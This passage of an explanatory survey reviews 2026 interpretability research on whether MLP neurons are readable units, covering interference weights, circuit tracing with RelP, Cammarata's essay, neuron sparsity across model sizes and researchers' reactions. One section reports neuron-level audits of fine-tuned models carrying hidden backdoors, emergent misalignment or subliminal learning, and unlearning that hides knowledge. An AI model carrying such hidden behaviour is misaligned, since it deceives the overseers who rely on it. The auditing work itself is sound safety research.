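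The team describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in its announcement post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Applying it at scale would be a large step, since even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the medical study is about a hundred times larger than the model they decomposed.

### Weights that connect things for no reason

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows why reading the weights between units can mislead, even when the units are good. The three Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 latents. They then calculated the direct connection from each unit to each other unit, which they call a *virtual weight*. The virtual weight between a latent and an output token is the dot product of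 the direction the latent writes and the direction that raises the token's score.

All of these directions must share a residual stream with 256 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.06. The 4,096 latents and 4,096 tokens form about 17 million pairs, and a few of them would have a cosine above 0.3 by chance. Training can't adjust every pair separately, so some strong connections will serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight *interference* if it is irrelevant to the model's behaviour or makes it worse.

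The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse, though other parts of the model usually outweigh it. The example doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder, because both units in it are tokens.

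To find such weights, the team measured each weight's *effectiveness* and *helpfulness*. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the output probabilities over real text. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The top two were the weights to "T" and "E", in that order, and both are plausible continuations.

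A weight's size alone was an unreliable guide to its importance. The largest weights made sense and were helpful for a latent that responds to Chinese text, but they were misleading for one that responds to new lines in computer code. The largest positive weights for the newline latent came from token positions, and a second path through attention almost cancelled them. The direct weight from the newline token was small. The latent relied mainly on attention to detect code and on negative weights to keep it inactive on other kinds of blank space.

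The most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, but this still leaves many weights to read, because writing out every virtual weight turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. In a random sample, nearly half had a positive average effect. Keeping just enough virtual weights to preserve 90% of the total helpfulness would leave about 8 million, more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of units would need fewer connections.

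They expect parameter components to have the same problem, because those also read from and write to a crowded residual stream. If a subcomponent that writes "plural subject" has a large virtual weight to "are", an investigator still has to remove that connection and see whether the model gets more verbs wrong.

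## Using the network's own neurons instead

Researchers have to train sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter components, and all of these reproduce the original network with some error. MLP neurons need no extra training and introduce no error, because their values are the activation itself. The architecture also makes them natural axes for the activations. Most researchers had still set them aside because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake, or at least premature.

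### Two changes to circuit tracing

A *circuit* is a small set of units that accounts for some behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. They used four kinds of sentence, one of which ("The secretaries near the cars") has the same structure as "The keys to the cabinet". For each kind, they chose units using 300 pairs of sentences that require different verb forms, then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

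In the test, they set every unit outside the circuit to its average value and measured the margin between the right and wrong verb forms. If the margin is 4 in the full model and 0 when every unit has its average value, a circuit that gives a margin of 3.8 has a *faithfulness* of 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their averages, which should bring the margin close to 0.

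Earlier comparisons of this kind made neurons look much worse than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices. The first is where to read the MLP block. Earlier work used the block's output, which comes after the second matrix, the *down projection*. The neurons are the numbers that go into that matrix. If one neuron has a value of 2 and writes along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the output is (1, 1, 1, 1), and a circuit made of output coordinates needs all four to capture what that neuron did. Reading before the down projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

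The second choice is the attribution method. The usual one, *integrated gradients*, moves a unit in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradient over the steps. It needed ten backward passes here and tends to be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with *RelP*, which needs only one pass. RelP freezes part of each nonlinear operation at its current value, so that the rest is linear.

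Llama's neurons, for example, use the function x·σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and works like a gate. At x = −1.28 the function's value is −0.28, but its curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient attributes none of that value to x. RelP freezes σ(x) at 0.22 and multiplies it by −1.28, which attributes the whole −0.28 to x. It also freezes the normalisation and the attention pattern (how much each token attends to every other). These shortcuts affect only the choice of neurons, since the tests of the finished circuits used the original model.

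With both changes, about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, about as well as SAE circuits of the same size. One neuron at two different tokens counts as two units here. Results for two Gemma models supported the same conclusion.

The comparison used one public set of SAEs for Llama, and a better set might do better, so I would not read the result as a defeat for SAEs in general. It does remove a common reason for training them, the belief that circuits made of neurons would be hopelessly large. The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because every attention head kept running during the tests. The figure counts the neurons that the choice of verb depends on, given everything else in the model.

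### Twenty-three neurons for Dallas

To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for this question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, then picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fall into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used a cross-layer transcoder to find the same six groups in a different model.

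Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups (all but the "state" group), and the changes fit each group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

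The match with the transcoder is good evidence that the groups are not an artifact of either method. But the diagram covers less than a tenth of the traced neurons, and people chose those neurons because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to read, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

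### The cat-and-car neuron again

The idea reached a much larger audience in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, withdrew evidence he had helped publish against treating neurons as the network's real units. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, the start-up that led the work on parameter decomposition, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

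The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, adds that fox faces and jets of flame also activate the neuron, while round things make its value negative.

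On this account, the old tools caused the mistake. Researchers used an algorithm that adjusts an artificial image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The classifier's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so these images tended to show whiskers and fur whether or not those features were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team kept the algorithm closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what makes the neuron's value most negative.

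The flames are useful evidence because treating the neuron as a mixture of "cat" and "car" would not have predicted them. Still, a person who looks long enough can find a shared shape in almost any two groups of pictures. A stricter test would choose photographs in advance, including cats with no visible V shape and unrelated V-shaped objects, and check whether the shape predicts the neuron's response better than the type of object does.

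The essay also withdraws the circuit that first introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature appeared to be spread across a group of dog neurons. At the time, Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical-looking things that face the camera, which would include a car seen from the front.

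InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, and reports that later improvements to it make 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

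### Squeezing a layer to ten neurons

Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together. Leiphone describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so information can't bypass it. The ten neurons were still readable but broader. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

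This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the 2022 toy model, the network packed features together only when they were sparse. Curves occur in almost every photograph, so the toy model doesn't predict much packing in a layer that detects them. Thousands of rare features, such as facts about individual people, would be a harder case, and language models have to handle many of these.

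Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as the example of two rotated features showed. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds another cause, features that the network represents nonlinearly. So even if Cammarata is right that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, we need separate evidence that a language model's neurons are good units.

### One main job for nine poles in ten

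For language models, Cammarata counts *poles* instead of neurons. A neuron in a gated MLP can take positive or negative values, and each sign is one pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes it easier to find units with one job. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons can have two jobs in total, one for each sign, as the neuron for V shapes and round shapes would. Counting poles is reasonable when comparing neurons with SAE latents, which usually take only positive values, but "90% of neurons respond to one thing" would be a stronger claim.

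The 90% is also far higher than the figure from an earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 and which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so we can't infer from the difference how much neurons themselves have changed.

Most of the neurons that still look polysemantic show what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last responses would think them unrelated.

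The explanation is plausible for that neuron, but it could become too easy to apply, because almost any two concepts can be connected with enough steps. Leiphone gives a longer example, in which a neuron's responses spread from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in flower fields and finally to broccoli. The explanation can be tested, because the intermediate responses should appear earlier in training than the later ones. Cammarata reports that this is true wherever he has watched neurons develop. A useful control would be to give people pairs of concepts from different neurons and see how often they can find an equally convincing path.

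### Where to draw the line

The number of jobs a neuron has depends on which of its activations we count. In a note to the 90% estimate, Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The neuron has one job if we count only its strong activations, but several related jobs, or one rather vague job such as "sea travel around 1912", if we count them all.

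He prefers not to standardise the threshold across neurons and considers the exact score unimportant. He included a number because early readers felt lost without one. When he counted only strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% of what he examined was not an arbitrary mixture. This standard is more lenient than requiring one main job, since two related jobs also pass.

The estimate also depends on the measuring tool. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions because the tool covered only the preceding text. Closer inspection showed that the neuron often detects that "boat" is about to come next. A better tool can therefore reveal that two apparent functions are one, but a generous reader can also interpret two separate functions as one. The estimate alone can't distinguish these cases.

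### What happens when the weak activations go

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November with Cammarata as a co-author, presents Goodfire's more technical case. It gives a less arbitrary reason for ignoring weak activations, which is that the model hardly depends on them.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a *router* chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability.

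That is a small effect for removing so much, but it's an average over ordinary text. An activation that hardly affects the average could still be essential in a rare sentence, and faults are often rare. Someone debugging the cabinet sentence would need to repeat the test on that sentence before ignoring its weak activations.

Tigges and colleagues studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons it affects, in many contexts. They then grouped these small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and describe the strong activations as having a small set of functions, not always one.

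The paper also includes random-direction baselines. These are important because Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that the strongest examples for a random mixture of neurons can also seem to share a theme. If random directions had equally few modes, the result would reflect the grouping method and not anything special about neurons.

### Can a description predict the neuron?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. They then tested the descriptions in three ways that go beyond judging whether the text sounds right.

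In the first test, another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. This is the easiest test, since a random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado. Distinguishing them from passages about Utah or Wyoming would be harder, and would test whether the description is specific enough.

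The second test replaced the neuron's values with ones that a model predicted from the description, token by token. In the range of strong activations, the predicted values recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. For example, if removing a neuron added 0.010 to the loss, and at most 0.008 of this was recoverable, a typical description would recover about 0.006. This is better evidence than the first test because it depends on what the network does with the neuron's value. A description that fitted only the best examples would leave most of the damage in place.

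In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that missed the main cause of a neuron's activity would be unlikely to lead to such text. But the test covers only a neuron's strongest activations, where Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions are most precise.

### What a neuron writes

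All of this work starts with what makes a neuron active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) start instead with what a neuron adds to the residual stream. When a neuron has the value a, it adds a·w, where w is its column of the down projection. The inputs that activate a neuron may vary widely, but w is the same for all of them, so the neuron can only add more or less of the same vector, or its opposite.

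To put w into words they use the *J-lens*, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It finds the concepts that a model is ready to express at some point in its processing. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the calculation, one makes a small change to the residual stream at a given layer and records how the final layer moves. Averaging over many positions and prompts gives a matrix J. With U for the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, the neuron's typical effect on those scores is

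change in scores ≈ a · U J w

The largest entries show which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". A language model wrote a description of the neuron from the text that activates it, and that description doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output has one simple role.

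Shone and Dunlap, who did this work at Anthropic, use the lens to answer three objections to using neurons. The first is that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This fits the architecture, since all the layers read from and write to one running sum. It is also evidence against another objection, that layers represent concepts in different ways, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 25.

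The third objection to using neurons is that a model spreads each fact over many of them. Proponents agree that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still understand how the model recalls it.

The answer to the first objection relies on the lens, which describes a neuron by the tokens it promotes. That suits a neuron that adds "John" but may not suit one that mainly changes where a later head attends. A neuron that carries "plural subject" might promote "are", "have" and "were", which would be easy to recognise, or it might affect the verb only through other neurons. So the 1% figure can't show how many roles a neuron has in the whole computation.

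### Detection, steering and audits

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated each one most strongly, its description and its J-lens results. This required no labelled examples or additional training.

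The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This agrees with the earlier comparisons, in which a probe was hard to beat once labels existed. Adding a neuron's output vector w to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

Auditing fine-tuned models may be the best use of neurons. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model corresponds to the same neuron in the original, and an auditor can compare the two models neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with hidden backdoors, models with emergent misalignment and models affected by *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. The neurons helped an auditor find the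 hidden behaviour. To make a similar comparison for GPT-4o, OpenAI first had to train an SAE with 2.1 million latents.

They also used a public test of cybersecurity knowledge to examine *unlearning*, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tried appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. Testing the model only with questions could miss this, because a model that can't reach its knowledge may give the same wrong answers as one that has lost it.

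### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were *dense*, meaning that they use every neuron for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study allowed loss to rise by up to 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

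The share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, which supports Goodfire's account. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The same happened in every dense family.

| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
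| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also corrects the 7.8% figure for the share of active neurons kept in Goodfire's own test model. Tigges and colleagues left one *shared expert*, which is active for every token, out of the count. With it included, their rule keeps about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit.

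The neurons inside experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The study doesn't include this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not apply there.

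The neurons could still be readable, since a model could need 286,000 of them for a token and have a good description for each one. A larger model also represents more about every token, so we would expect it to use more units of any kind. Still, the rising number is evidence against large models being easy to read. It is also compatible with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because getting one verb right takes far fewer neurons than preserving the whole distribution of next words.

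### How other researchers reacted

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review collected on 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture.

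Potts's first point was fair in October but is less so now, because the November papers report experiments that other people can repeat, and inneratom-ai has already repeated one. The second point still holds for many problems, because a good description of each neuron wouldn't by itself explain how thousands of them produce a plan or a lie. That is also the most natural reading of Hilton's figure, which concerns how much people have explained, not how much they could explain.

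Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far. He doesn't think the essay is a full solution, and how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

Outsiders also can't check the models that matter most for safety. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the results apply to models with non-public architectures, though at least some of the work probably transfers. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

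### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in August 2026, starts from the opposite view, that neurons are polysemantic and each contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. It also says that models use superposition to fit in more circuits. Much of this disagreement may go away if superposition occurs in only part of the network.

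Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model that is using most of its capacity to have something like superposition in its residual stream but not among its MLP neurons, and gives four reasons.

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it is worth.
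- Parameter decomposition found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons.

The 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or about 112 neurons per dimension, so their output directions have to overlap. A single MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, more than three times the number of dimensions in the stream, so there is less pressure to pack features together inside it.

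Suppose the stream contains 100 concepts, each with strength 1 and in a random direction. A neuron that reads one concept picks up interference from the rest, with a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A threshold in the neuron can remove most of this noise. If the neuron's value stood for several concepts at once, later layers would have to separate them again, and the errors would build up from layer to layer.

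The fourth reason relies on the decomposition, which missed part of what the small model could do. The missing part may need more units. Toy networks, including Braun and colleagues' test cases, can also compute more functions than they have neurons. It is unclear whether training a language model leads to the same solution. Linsefors gives reasons to doubt it but no direct measurement.

Linsefors also considers how a model without superposition in its neurons could know more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron suggests that the model could use a different combination of neurons for each fact. The neuron contributes to at least two facts, each of which also involves other neurons, and there are 166 million ways to choose three neurons out of a thousand. Someone could call this superposition too, since each neuron takes part in many facts. But the "John" neuron adds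 the same thing, "John", every time, so a person can learn once what it adds and apply that to every fact where it appears.

### Attention and combinations of neurons

Neurons have the advantage that two teams studying the same model will always agree on what the units are, which isn't true of SAE latents. But only the MLP blocks have neurons, and the queries, keys and values in attention heads have no natural axes to use as units instead. Parameter decomposition can split an attention layer into parts, which is one reason to keep working on it even if neurons turn out to be good units for MLPs.

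The residual stream also isn't made of neurons. Many neurons and attention heads may contribute to its direction for "plural subject", so measuring how strongly the model represents that concept at "cabinet" still requires a probe or a difference of means.

Some concepts are also spread over many neurons, so no single neuron reveals them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Bau and colleagues had found that single units in such a network match labelled concepts far better than random mixtures do. These findings are compatible because a random mixture is a much weaker baseline than a direction chosen to fit the data. The circles that Llama uses for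 addition are also spread over many neurons, since a single neuron can respond to some positions on a circle but can't represent the whole circle.

For the cabinet sentence, the investigator can start quickly by using one backward pass with RelP to rank the neurons that favour "is" over "are". Each neuron already has a fixed output vector to read. If the top neurons all respond to singular subjects, they may be responding correctly to what they receive, because an attention head has passed on the number of "cabinet" instead of "keys". RelP can't reveal this because it holds the attention pattern fixed. The investigator would have to copy the attention pattern from a similar sentence that the model gets right, such as "The keys to the cabinets", and check whether the verb changes.
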